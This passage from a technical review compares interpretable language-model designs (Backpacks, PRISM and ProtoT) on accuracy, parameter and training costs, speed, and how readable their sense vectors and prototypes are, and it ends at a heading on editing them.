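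Ley and colleagues gave PRISM and its baseline the same Transformer, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and 10 billion tokens of text. They trained four sizes, from 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained the largest size again on a sample of Nemotron-CC, another web collection, with code and scientific data added. The two collections use different vocabularies, so perplexities on one can't be compared with perplexities on the other.

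Yordanov and colleagues kept the depth, width and general training recipe fixed and changed only the part of the network that moves information between positions. They compared ProtoT mainly with a Transformer in the style of LLaMA-3, and also with Mamba and DeltaNet, which, like ProtoT, avoid comparing every position with every other. For each architecture, they ran 50 trials to find a good batch size and learning rate, and averaged each trial over three training runs. This is the most careful tuning of the three studies, but the models are the smallest. The larger ProtoT has 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so it is narrower than the smallest PRISM model. The dataset contains 250 million tokens.

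### Backpacks: equal perplexity, weaker grammar

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 110 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Transformer Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 201 | 21.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 |
| Backpack Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 49.0 | 76.2 |
| Transformer Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 52.8 | 80.4 |
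| Backpack Small | 170M | 20.1 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 40.9 | 76.3 |
| Transformer Small | 124M | 20.2 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 42.2 | 81.9 |

LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of passages chosen so that the word depends on the broad context. BLiMP measures how often a model gives the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of nearly identical ones, where guessing would score 50%.

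On held-out text from the training collection, the two Small models perform almost equally well. The Backpack does better on LAMBADA and Wikitext and clearly worse on BLiMP. Hewitt and colleagues call the pattern curious and don't explain it. One possible reason, which these runs don't test, is that grammatical choices often require a model to suppress a word that the nearby text makes likely, which is awkward with weights that can't be negative.

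The trend across sizes is less favourable to the Backpack than the tie suggests. Its perplexity advantage on OpenWebText falls from 8% at the Micro size to 4% and then to less than 1%, although it has at least a third more parameters at every size. On BLiMP, the Transformers gain 4.1 points from Micro to Small and the Backpacks only 0.7, so the Transformers' lead grows from 2.2 points to 5.6. Three sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but if both trends continued, a Backpack of a billion parameters would fall behind the Transformer inside it. Hewitt and colleagues describe the Backpack's viability at larger scales as a fundamental uncertainty.

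### PRISM: a gap that depends on the run

| Training text and size | Perplexity, baseline | Perplexity, PRISM | Increase | Benchmark average, baseline | Benchmark average, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, 124M | 21.45 | 23.56 | 10% | 44.23 | 42.91 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 350M | 17.83 | 20.22 | 13% | 46.20 | 44.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 760M | 16.18 | 18.38 | 14% | 47.35 | 45.22 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.6B | 15.24 | 15.96 | 5% | 48.89 | 48.95 |
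| Nemotron, 1.6B | 15.50 | 17.90 | 15% | 49.67 | 47.32 |

All ten models were trained on 10 billion tokens. The benchmark average covers seven tests of common sense, science knowledge and reading, all given without worked examples.

Ley and colleagues summarise these results by saying that PRISM matches its baselines or stays within 2.5 percentage points of them. That is correct for the averages, but the perplexity results are less favourable. A perplexity 14% higher means that the model assigns the correct next token about 12% less probability, on a geometric average. The PRISM model with 760 million parameters has a higher perplexity and a lower benchmark average than the ordinary model with 350 million, so at that size the readable output layer worsens both measures more than halving the model would.

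The differences between benchmark averages also look small because some of the tests hardly distinguish these models. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, every model scored between 49.9% and 53.8%, close to guessing. Scores fluctuate widely on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. At 760 million parameters, PRISM scored 53.2% on BoolQ and the baseline scored 62.2%, which accounts for more than half of the gap between their averages. Scores are steadier on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. At the largest size, PRISM trailed the baseline on HellaSwag by 0.8 points after training on FineWeb-Edu and by 4.8 points after training on Nemotron.

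The best result in the table comes from the 1.6-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, but that model differs from the three smaller ones in more than size. The smaller models had 8,192 prototypes and kept up to 256 of them active for each token. For the largest, Ley and colleagues report what they call a later, stronger run, with 16,384 prototypes, at most 32 active, and half the weight on the clustering losses. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop in the accuracy gap from 14% to 5% is due to size. The Nemotron run also has 1.6 billion parameters, and its gap is the widest of all. It is encouraging that the run with the shortest explanations came closest to its baseline, while the smaller models lost more accuracy with explanations up to eight times as long.

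Weaker clustering losses may be part of the reason. They interfere less with next-word prediction, but they also pull the prototypes less strongly towards real text. In the run that matched its baseline, the average similarity between a prototype and its closest hidden state was 0.943, the lowest of all the reported runs. Lower similarity did not always come with better accuracy, though. The Nemotron run had the next-lowest similarity, 0.957, and the largest increase in perplexity over its baseline.

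The drop in accuracy must come from training, since the prototype layer leaves the logits unchanged. Its size was hard to predict from the small experiments on children's stories, where adding the clustering losses raised perplexity by less than 1%. However, both models in that comparison were trained with the reconstruction loss, which also affects what the Transformer learns. A run on web text with the reconstruction loss but not the clustering losses would show which of them reduces accuracy.

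### ProtoT: behind attention, level with its own class

| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average | Judged text quality (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style Transformer | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

ProtoT's perplexity is 14% higher than that of the LLaMA-style model. The gap was 15% in a smaller experiment with half the layers, half the width and about a nineteenth of the documents, so it barely changed with scale. Yordanov and colleagues argue that Mamba and DeltaNet are fairer comparisons because their computation also grows linearly with text length, and ProtoT's perplexity falls between theirs. They also note that ProtoT is a first version, while the competing designs have been refined for years. Both points are reasonable, but someone who chooses ProtoT over a standard Transformer still gets higher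 perplexity.

ProtoT trailed the LLaMA-style model on all nine tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark on which researchers fine-tune a model before testing it. The gap was only 0.8 points for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but 12.1 points for rating how similar two sentences are, where ProtoT also fell behind DeltaNet. The choice of learning rates may explain part of the shortfall, since Yordanov and colleagues chose each model's rate on two of the tasks and kept it for the rest.

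ProtoT rated higher than the LLaMA-style model on text quality. A language-model judge compared pairs of generated texts, and Yordanov and colleagues converted its verdicts into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. ProtoT's 46-point lead means it would win about 57% of comparisons with the LLaMA-style model, counting a tie as half a win. The lead is modest and reflects the judge's preferences. The LLaMA-style model assigns higher probability to real text and does better after fine-tuning, so the ratings are weak evidence that ProtoT makes up for this when generating text.

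ProtoT's most serious weakness appears with longer contexts. In the smaller setting, each architecture trained on contexts of 256 to 2,048 tokens:

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style Transformer | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| DeltaNet | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| ProtoT | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| ProtoT, twice the width | 70.3 | 70.2 |
| ProtoT, twice the layers | 71.6 | 71.8 |
| ProtoT, twice the prototypes | 76.3 | 76.1 |

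These perplexities are high because the models are tiny and trained on just 18,000 documents. ProtoT's gap to the LLaMA-style model grows from 15% at 256 tokens to 29% at 1,024 and 34% at 2,048, and its perplexity rises when the context doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. Widening the vectors helps most, which suggests that the channels are too narrow. Yordanov and colleagues therefore expect larger models to handle longer contexts. But even the double-width version barely improves beyond 1,024 tokens, and at 2,048 it is still 13% worse than a LLaMA-style model half as wide.

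### Classifiers with fixed word scores

Aug-Linear, whose coefficients never change with context, was several points less accurate than a fine-tuned BERT. A Backpack also keeps its word vectors fixed, but it uses an entire Transformer to adjust their weights to the context, which lets it match that Transformer's perplexity.

### The price in parameters

Hewitt and colleagues describe the Backpack's extra parameters as a tax for the interface that the sense vectors provide. They trained no Transformer of the same total size, so the table above does not show how much accuracy those parameters would have bought elsewhere. One can estimate it from their own Transformers. Going from 70 to 124 million parameters lowered perplexity from 24.5 to 20.2. If perplexity falls by a constant factor for each proportional increase in size, a Transformer with 100 million parameters would have a perplexity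 of about

$$24.5 \times \left(\frac{20.2}{24.5}\right)^{0.62} \approx 21.7, \qquad \text{where } 0.62 \approx \frac{\ln(100/70)}{\ln(124/70)}$$

The Backpack with 100 million parameters reached 23.5, about 8% worse than the estimate for a Transformer of the same size. At 40 million parameters, the same calculation gives 30.7 for a Transformer, and the Backpack's 31.5 is 3% worse. These estimates are only interpolations between single training runs, but they suggest that the Backpack loses some accuracy, as PRISM and ProtoT do, despite the apparent tie.

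The number of senses matters more than the number of parameters they add. Hewitt and colleagues trained Mini-sized Backpacks for half the usual number of steps and changed only how many senses each token has:

| Senses per token | Total parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3M | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6M | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5M | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2M | 24.1 |

The Transformer has 72.7 million parameters in every row. Going from one sense to four makes the model less than 2% larger but cuts perplexity by 24%, an improvement that the added size can't explain. It more likely comes from relaxing the limit described earlier, that with one sense the output must be a weighted average of one vector per token. The last step, from 16 senses to 64, cuts perplexity by 7% but adds nearly 20 million parameters, so flexibility and size may both contribute. That step also makes the explanation longer,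 because with 64 senses and a full context each logit is a sum of 32,768 terms, four times as many as with 16.

In the models Ley and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu, PRISM's prototype bank amounts to only 5.1% of the Transformer's parameters at the smallest size and 1.7% at the largest. Deleting the bank after training would free this memory but would not restore the lost accuracy, because that loss comes from the Transformer's weights. One cannot delete a Backpack's sense vectors, because they produce the prediction, but after training one can store them in a table and load only those for the tokens in the text.

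ProtoT needs no extra parameters. In the speed tests by Yordanov and colleagues, it had 12.2 million, compared with 12.9 million for the LLaMA-style model of the same depth and width.

### The price in training text

An interpretable model may reach the baseline's accuracy if it trains for longer. Hewitt and colleagues report that Backpacks took longer to converge than Transformers, but don't say how much longer. Their Small Backpack matched the Small Transformer's accuracy after 52 billion tokens, about 300 for each of the Backpack's parameters. A shorter run would probably have favoured the Transformer.

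For PRISM, one can put a number on the extra text. Ley and colleagues trained the largest model on up to 50 billion tokens of Nemotron, while its baseline stopped at 10 billion:

| Model and training tokens | Perplexity | Benchmark average | Average without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 10 billion | 15.50 | 49.67 | 48.05 |
| PRISM, 10 billion | 17.90 | 47.32 | 45.31 |
| PRISM, 20 billion | 17.19 | 46.74 | 45.67 |
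| PRISM, 30 billion | 16.62 | 49.09 | 47.11 |
| PRISM, 40 billion | 15.59 | 49.11 | 47.96 |
| PRISM, 50 billion | 15.26 | 49.75 | 48.32 |

The benchmark average dips at 20 billion tokens only because of BoolQ, and without that test it rises at every step. PRISM overtakes the baseline on both measures between 40 and 50 billion tokens, so it needs four to five times as much text. On FineWeb-Edu, it is already ahead at 20 billion tokens, with a perplexity of 14.78 against 15.24 and a benchmark average of 49.94 against 48.89. The additional 10 billion tokens there were a second pass through the same text, so catching up took more computing but no new data.

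The model trained on 50 billion tokens of Nemotron caught up with a baseline that stopped at 10 billion, so the result does not show that it would match a baseline trained for as long. An ordinary model would also have improved with 50 billion tokens, but Ley and colleagues did not train one. The largest baseline had processed only about six tokens per parameter when it stopped, compared with about 80 for the smallest, so its perplexity was probably still falling quickly. It is unknown whether the gap would close, persist or widen if both models were trained for longer. A baseline trained on the full 50 billion tokens would be the most informative addition to these results.

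### The price in speed

A Backpack computes everything its Transformer does and then adds up the sense vectors, so it takes longer to run. On one GPU, Hewitt and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds for the Small Backpack to process 32 texts of 512 tokens, against 0.26 seconds for the Transformer alone. Backpacks took about 1.4 times as long at all three sizes. Comparing models by running time gives nearly the same result as comparing them by parameters. The Mini Backpack took 0.21 seconds and had a perplexity of 23.5. Interpolating between the two larger Transformers, which took 0.15 and 0.26 seconds, gives a perplexity of about 21.8 for a Transformer of that speed.

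PRISM's layer slows training only slightly and needs little extra memory. At 1.6 billion parameters, Ley and colleagues measured a training speed of 40,400 tokens per second, 97.3% of the baseline's 41,500, and peak memory rose from 49.1 to 50.9 gigabytes. The speed comparison is per token. If PRISM needs four to five times as many tokens to reach a given perplexity, as on Nemotron, it also needs four to five times as much computation, and the 3% loss of speed is small by comparison.

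ProtoT, by contrast, was designed to need little computation but is slow at ordinary text lengths. Yordanov and colleagues trained it at 25.2 steps per second with batches of 32 texts, compared with 55.1 for the LLaMA-style model. With batches of 128, the speeds were 7.6 and 23.6. ProtoT needs about 16% fewer arithmetic operations per text, so the delay comes from software. Programmers have spent years optimising self-attention for graphics processors, and similar effort might remove some of ProtoT's disadvantage. In these tests, ProtoT already trains more than twice as fast as Mamba. It also trains faster than DeltaNet, though DeltaNet ran without its specially optimised code.

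With very long texts, the order changes. The next table gives the number of complete passes through a text per second:

| Text length in tokens | LLaMA-style | ProtoT | Mamba | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 100.5 | 38.7 | 35.5 | 43.5 |
| 16,384 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 40.2 |
| 32,768 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 9.4 |

ProtoT becomes faster than self-attention at about 32,000 tokens and is three times as fast at 131,000, though DeltaNet is 14 times as fast as ProtoT at that length. The perplexity tests stop at 2,048 tokens, and ProtoT had already stopped benefiting from additional context by then. Its speed advantage therefore begins at about sixteen times the longest context for which anyone has reported its accuracy. Processing a long document quickly is of limited value if the model makes poor use of the earlier pages, so the benefit depends on whether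 larger versions overcome this bottleneck.

### How far the results extend

The largest Backpack model in these comparisons has 170 million parameters and the largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion, while ProtoT's models are smaller still. Guide Labs, where work on PRISM began, has built a larger model with a related design. This model, Steerling, has eight billion parameters, and its predictions pass through named concepts instead of prototypes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's study of such models, found a small, constant performance gap as training compute grew a thousandfold.

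Neither word sums nor prototypes have a comparable record. The Backpack's results get worse relative to its baseline across three model sizes, ProtoT's gap is about the same at two sizes, and PRISM's gap changes with the training text and the prototype settings. A constant gap for concepts makes a constant gap for prototypes more plausible, because both methods split a Transformer's final hidden state and keep a remainder. It is weaker evidence about Backpacks, which restrict the output itself.

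## What the learned senses and prototypes encode

A readable design is worth the lower accuracy, extra parameters or extra training text only if people can tell what its parts represent. To find out what a sense vector or prototype represents, researchers look for a theme in the words it scores highest or the passages that activate it most strongly.

### Reading a sense by its top words

For five of the 16 senses of "science" in a Backpack, the highest-scoring tokens that Hewitt and colleagues list include:

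| Sense of "science" | High-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| 3 | fiction, fictional, literacy, denial |
| 7 | replication, citation, Hubble, Discovery |
| 8 | clones, experiments, mage, rats |
| 9 | religion, rology, hydra, religions |
| 10 | settled, settle, unsett |

Sense 3 favours words that follow "science" in set phrases, such as "science fiction" and "science denial". Sense 10 matches the claim that the science is settled, and sense 8 suggests laboratory work. Sense 9 starts with religion, but "hydra" and the fragment "rology" don't fit that theme.

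Senses with the same number often play similar roles for different words. Hewitt and colleagues named four of these roles themselves:

| Sense | Role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | next piece of text | "pizza": cutter, maker; "interest": rate, waiver |
| 7 | associations of proper nouns | "Apple": macOS, Siri; "Messi": Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | relatedness | "tasty": culinary, delicious; "quickly": quick, fast |
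| 14 | objects of verbs, dependents of nouns | "build": bridges, wall; "importance": maintaining, teamwork |

The role of a numbered sense does not carry over to every word. Sense 7 of "science" favours "replication" and "citation", although "science" is not a proper noun. Sense 10 of "science" favours "settled", while sense 10 of many profession words encodes gender stereotypes. A reader therefore has to inspect the senses of each word separately. The model has about 804,000 sense vectors, so a few dozen examples can't show how many have a clear theme.

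Training favors senses that differ from one another. Hewitt and colleagues point out that if one sense of every word were a fixed combination of the others, the model would in effect have fewer senses, and so a higher perplexity. This explains why the sense vectors are distinct, but not why a person should be able to name the differences.

Lists of top words also leave out negative scores. For sense 10 of "nurse", the two highest-scoring words that Hewitt and colleagues report are "professional" (+12.21) and "She" (+11.62). The same sense has scores of −13.38 for "himself" and −13.24 for "His", so it lowers male pronouns more than it raises "She". For "developer", all seven words that they list as strongly affected have negative scores, led by "She" at −15.27. A reader who saw only the highest-scoring words would miss this stereotype. Printing the lowest-scoring words as well would avoid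 the problem with almost no extra work.

### Comparing senses with human ratings

Hewitt and colleagues also tested the senses against human ratings of how similar or related pairs of words are. They used Spearman correlation to compare the ranking of pairs by these ratings with the ranking by cosine similarity of the words' sense vectors. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The similarity ratings come from SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, and the relatedness ratings come from RG-65 and WS-353.

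| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WS-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| GPT-J-6B embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| 124M Transformer embeddings | 0.478 | 0.363 | 0.634 | 0.681 |
| Backpack sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Lowest similarity of all 16 senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
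| Best specialised single-vector method | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |

GPT-J-6B is a Transformer with about 35 times as many parameters as the Backpack. Sense 12 beats its embeddings on three datasets and falls slightly behind on RG-65, where a gap of 0.012 on 65 pairs means little. But the comparison uses only GPT-J's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before processing any context. A Transformer can compute a word's meaning in later layers, so less of that meaning has to be in its embeddings. The result shows that a Backpack stores more information about words in its fixed vectors, but doesn't show that it captures more about them overall. The comparison also uses the best of the Backpack's 16 senses, while GPT-J has one embedding per token.

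High correlations do not show that any single vector has a nameable meaning, because cosine similarity compares two vectors without considering which words they make more likely. The differences between senses are more informative. Sense 14, whose role involves the objects of verbs, does best on verb similarity and worse than sense 12 on the other three datasets. Taking the lowest of the 16 similarities works best on SimLex-999 and poorly on WS-353. A possible explanation is that related words such as "coffee" and "cup" share some uses but not all, while near-synonyms share most of them.

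### Building Chinese words from characters

Sun and Hewitt's character-level Chinese models are the first Backpacks for a language other than English. They are a harder test of the senses than English models, in which many tokens are whole words. Sun and Hewitt distinguish three kinds of word that put different demands on the senses. In a compound, each character contributes some meaning, as in 手机 ("mobile phone"), from "hand" and "machine". In a loanword such as 马赛克 ("mosaic"), the characters only represent sounds. A four-character idiom refers to a longer story, as in 画蛇添足 (literally "drawing a snake and adding feet"), which means spoiling something by doing more than necessary.

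Sun and Hewitt trained the models on 14.3 gigabytes of encyclopedia entries, news, and questions with answers. They matched each Backpack with a Transformer trained on the same data with the same settings and random seed. They removed one layer from the Backpack's internal Transformer to compensate for the layers that compute senses and weights, so nearly all the remaining extra parameters are in the sense vectors.

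| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Correct word, first guess | Correct word in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, micro | 27M | 16.25 | 2.98% | 7.46% |
| Transformer, micro | 18M | 16.66 | 2.44% | 5.51% |
| Backpack, small | 134M | 9.18 | 4.16% | 10.6% |
| Transformer, small | 104M | 8.87 | 4.27% | 10.42% |

The last two columns come from a test in which the model must supply a missing word near the end of a passage of at least 150 characters. Sun and Hewitt report that the Backpack has similar perplexity to the Transformer and predicts words much better, but the improvement is clear only at the micro size. The Backpack's perplexity is 2.5% lower than the Transformer's at that size and 3.5% higher at the small size. As in English, the Backpack does worse relative to the Transformer at the larger size.

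The senses again have partly readable roles. Sense 10 gives high scores to characters that complete a word. For 天 ("sky" or "day"), these include the second characters of "Tianjin" and "distant land". Sun and Hewitt describe sense 12 as relatedness in meaning, and its top characters for 天 mean "early", "night" and "wake up". For 进 ("enter"), however, they mean "step", "must", "blanket", "lie" and "whirlpool". "Step" combines with "enter" to form the word for progress, but the rest have little to do with entering. In their longer list of examples, Sun and Hewitt widen the label to "relatedness or composition", which fits more of the characters but is less specific.

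To see how characters form words, Sun and Hewitt measured each character's share of the weight that the model gives to the whole word. For a word with characters $x_1, \dots, x_p$ and sense number $s$, character $i$ has the share

$$\lambda_{si} = \frac{\alpha_{si}}{\sum_{m=1}^{p}\alpha_{sm}}$$

averaged over the positions after the word. They placed 326 words in seven short prompts, such as "The meaning of … is" and "I think …", and checked how far the shares moved from their average:

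| Kind of word | Within 10% | Between 10% and 20% | More than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 compounds | 69.53% | 26.61% | 4.06% |
| 102 loanwords | 60.60% | 29.64% | 9.76% |
| 104 idioms | 84.94% | 13.94% | 1.20% |

The proportions are nearly fixed for most words. One exception is 孤独 ("lonely"), whose shares moved by more than 20% for nine of the 16 senses, and Sun and Hewitt do not know why. The test was also mild, because its seven short prompts hardly vary the subject of the text. If the percentages are percentage points of share, the figure for idioms may be high partly because a character with about a quarter of the weight has less room to change than one with half.

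A mixture can have stable proportions without capturing the word's meaning. Sun and Hewitt tested the models on two sets of rated word pairs, representing each word by the average of its characters' vectors. The small Backpack's correlations with the ratings were 0.384 and 0.426, compared with 0.225 and 0.334 for the small Transformer's embeddings. The micro Backpack's correlation was higher than the micro Transformer's on the first set (0.335 versus 0.164) but lower on the second (0.226 versus 0.271). Vectors trained on whole words with word2vec's bag-of-words method had much higher correlations, at 0.561 and 0.626. The best sense was number 14 in the micro Backpack and number 9 in the small one, so a sense's number does not indicate its role in another model.

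Given the first three characters of the idiom about the snake, the model correctly predicted the fourth, "foot", but Sun and Hewitt could not find particular senses responsible for the prediction. No single sense was enough to produce the character, and none gave it an unusually high or low score. The prediction was the sum of many modest contributions. Each contribution is known exactly, but the top words of each sense do not explain why "foot" came next. Sun and Hewitt conclude that words built from characters, especially idioms, are harder to interpret than words with their own sense vectors.

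### Naming the themes of ProtoT's channels

Yordanov and colleagues interpreted ProtoT's prototypes by finding the text that writes most strongly to each channel, since the prototypes do not score the vocabulary directly and so have no list of top words. For each channel, they added up the write weights over each passage in a validation set and took the ten passages with the highest totals. They gave these passages and their most strongly activating tokens to a language-model judge, GPT-5.1. The judge named the main theme and scored how clearly it stood apart from others ("disentanglement") and how many passages contained it. It also counted unrelated themes, up to ten.

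Yordanov and colleagues applied the same procedure to their LLaMA-style Transformer, both to its attention heads and to the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on it. A null model served as a control. The figures are averages with standard deviations:

| Components | Disentanglement (1–10) | Reach of main theme (1–10) | Number of themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoT prototypes | 6.52 ± 1.93 | 7.88 ± 2.25 | 3.86 ± 1.94 |
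| Autoencoder features with highest variance | 5.91 ± 1.92 | 7.86 ± 1.84 | 4.33 ± 1.82 |
| Most frequent autoencoder features | 5.52 ± 1.81 | 7.47 ± 1.88 | 4.68 ± 1.82 |
| Attention heads | 5.02 ± 1.28 | 6.69 ± 1.84 | 5.02 ± 1.55 |
| Null model | 3.20 ± 1.02 | 4.03 ± 1.78 | 6.97 ± 1.28 |

ProtoT leads the better set of autoencoder features by 0.61 points on disentanglement, about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance that a random prototype scores higher than a random feature from that set is

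$$\Phi\left(\frac{6.52 - 5.91}{\sqrt{1.93^2 + 1.92^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(0.22) \approx 0.59$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would give 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.74 against an attention head and 0.94 against a component of the null model.

The averages could still differ reliably. ProtoT has 384 prototypes, and if the comparison used as many autoencoder features, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.14, so the choice of components would be unlikely to produce a gap of 0.61. This ignores variation between training runs, autoencoders and judges. The selection of features may also matter, since the most frequently active ones may be the least specific. The scores therefore support a modest average advantage for the prototypes over these autoencoder features, but they are weak evidence about any particular prototype. The prototypes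 and autoencoder features are practically equal in the reach of their main theme.

The judge finds themes readily, rating the main theme's reach at 4.03 even for the null model, so the useful baseline is the null model's score rather than the bottom of the scale. On disentanglement, ProtoT scores 3.32 points above the null model, and the better autoencoder set scores 2.71 points above it.

The number of themes gives the least support to the idea that each channel has one meaning. On average, the judge found nearly four unrelated themes in a channel's ten strongest-matching passages, where a theme should be clearest. Every token distributes its full write weight over the 32 channels of a layer, so each channel also receives a lot of text outside its top ten. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge such mixed prototypes and add that features found by post-hoc methods carry similar risks of over-interpretation.

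Ranking whole passages can also make a prototype look more abstract than it is. Yordanov and colleagues report that early layers tend to capture surface patterns and later ones more complex meanings, and they found prototypes for names, verbs, dates and illnesses. But one of their examples from the first layer is a prototype for stories set in schools. The write gate in that layer receives the embedding of one token at a time, so it can't recognise a story. It can respond to words such as "teacher" and "class", and passages that contain many of these words then rank highest. "School vocabulary" would more accurately describe what the gate detects.

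Some themes recur across training runs. In each of three ProtoT models with different random seeds, Yordanov and colleagues found a prototype that responded most strongly to terms related to COVID-19, though in a different layer each time. This makes it less likely that the theme was an accident of one run, but the prototypes may also respond to other things.

### How clustering makes prototypes more specific

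Ley and colleagues measured the specificity of PRISM's prototypes without a judge. On TinyStories, they trained versions of a 124-million-parameter model that differed in the strength of the clustering losses, the number of active prototypes and the size of the bank. They used two main measures. Coverage is the similarity between a prototype and the hidden state that matches it best in a large sample of validation text, averaged over the $K$ prototypes:

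$$\bar{R}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_t a_{t,i}$$

A coverage of 1 means that every prototype points in the same direction as some real hidden state. Weighted rank measures how highly the active prototypes rank the word being predicted, with lower values being better. Each prototype's scores give a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the measure averages the target word's position in these rankings, weighted by each prototype's contribution to that word's logit. For example, if two prototypes add 3 and 1 to the logit of "cake" and rank it second and thirtieth respectively, the weighted rank is $(3 \times 2 + 1 \times 30)/4 = 9$.

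| Setting changed | Value | Cross-entropy | Coverage | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | none | 1.2435 | 0.179 | 61.6 |
| | mild | 1.2448 | 0.942 | 12.8 |
| | standard | 1.2513 | 0.987 | 15.4 |
| | strong | 1.2734 | 0.997 | 11.7 |
| Active prototypes | 8 | 1.2528 | 0.989 | 5.3 |
| | 32 | 1.2502 | 0.985 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 1.2462 | 0.987 | 43.1 |
| Prototypes in the bank | 512 | 1.2491 | 0.994 | 12.1 |
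| | 2,048 | 1.2515 | 0.955 | 13.9 |
| | 4,096 | 1.2523 | 0.823 | 8.1 |

Unless the table gives another value, the models have standard clustering, 16 active prototypes and a bank of 1,024.

Standard clustering raises coverage from 0.179 to 0.987 and cross-entropy only from 1.2435 to 1.2513. Mild clustering achieves most of this gain in coverage with a sixth of the increase in cross-entropy. One of the clustering losses rewards almost exactly this coverage, so the gain is not independent evidence of meaning. No loss directly rewards a low weighted rank, so the drop in weighted rank from 61.6 to 15.4 is stronger evidence that clustering makes prototypes more specific.

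Weighted rank and coverage do not always agree. The largest of the four banks has the best weighted rank but the lowest coverage. If coverage uses the same activations as the loss, a prototype that never enters the top 16 counts as zero, and a larger bank probably has more such prototypes. Having fewer active prototypes improves weighted rank partly because the model drops the weakest matches from the average.

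In a sentence about a big, yummy cake for a friend's birthday, the prototype that contributed most without clustering favoured "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "cat". With clustering, the top prototype favoured "cake", "pastry", "batter" and "dessert", and the weighted rank fell from 198.0 to 6.0. In a sentence introducing a big, strong dragon, the standard model's top prototype favoured "story", "bird", "and" and "new", with a weighted rank of 360.2. With only eight active prototypes, the top words were "dragon", "knight" and "king", and the weighted rank was 6.7. With 4,096 prototypes in the bank, the weighted rank was 46.2.

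Ley and colleagues call these examples representative, but the changes in them are much larger than average. The standard model's rank of 360.2 for the dragon is more than 20 times its overall figure of 15.4. The example also shows that a bank with coverage of 0.987 can still explain a prediction through a prototype with no clear connection to it.

One reason may be that some prototypes are active almost everywhere. Ley and colleagues sampled pairs of tokens and found that 26.8% shared no active prototypes in the clustered model, compared with 6.6% without clustering. If a model used all 1,024 prototypes equally often and independently, two sets of 16 active prototypes would not overlap about $(1 - 16/1024)^{16} \approx 78\%$ of the time. The clustered model's figure is far lower, so a few prototypes must appear in a large share of predictions. A prototype that helps predict so many different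 words is unlikely to have a narrow meaning.

### Prototypes added to a finished model

Training a language model around prototypes gave much higher coverage than adding them to a finished model. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to their already trained TinyStories Transformer, the best coverage was 0.473, compared with 0.987 for PRISM trained from scratch. Without the small extra layer that adjusts the hidden states, adding the clustering losses raised coverage only from 0.338 to 0.358.

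The reverse measure, how close each hidden state is to its best prototype, was at most 0.317 for the added prototypes and 0.869 for PRISM. This gap is more informative than the gap in coverage. Copying 1,024 of a finished model's hidden states into the bank would easily give high coverage, since each prototype would then match at least one real state perfectly. The low coverage therefore reflects this training procedure, not a limit on prototypes added later. But copying would not bring all the other hidden states close to a prototype. When the Transformer and the prototypes train together, the hidden states can also move towards the bank.

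Ley and colleagues found further evidence that joint training changes the hidden states themselves. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final hidden states of three models and replaced the states with the autoencoders' reconstructions. Cross-entropy rose by 0.262 in PRISM, by 0.332 in the version without clustering losses and by 0.470 in the ordinary Transformer. PRISM's states are therefore easier to describe with a few active features, even when those features are not its own prototypes.

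### Labels for prototypes trained on web text

Ley and colleagues present a gallery of ten prototypes from their largest model trained on educational web pages. They chose prototypes from different categories and preferred those whose top words visibly agree with the nearest passages. One favours "streams", "rivers", "ponds" and "lakes", another continues "San" with "Francisco", "Diego" or "Antonio", and a third completes web addresses. The bank therefore contains clear themes as well as routine patterns of web text, but the gallery can't show how common such clarity is because the selection favoured clear examples.

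A prototype's label can be doubtful even when it fits the top words. Claude Sonnet 4 named prototype 8630, whose top words include "purpose", "belonging" and "identity", "psychological concepts". But the two nearest passages that Ley and colleagues print both end in "a sense of", and all these words are common ways to complete that phrase. The prototype may encode the phrase more than the subject. The strongest matches alone can't settle the question because they have both features, but one could check whether the prototype is also active in passages about psychology that end differently, such as "Many teenagers struggle with their".

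## What happens when a sense or prototype is edited

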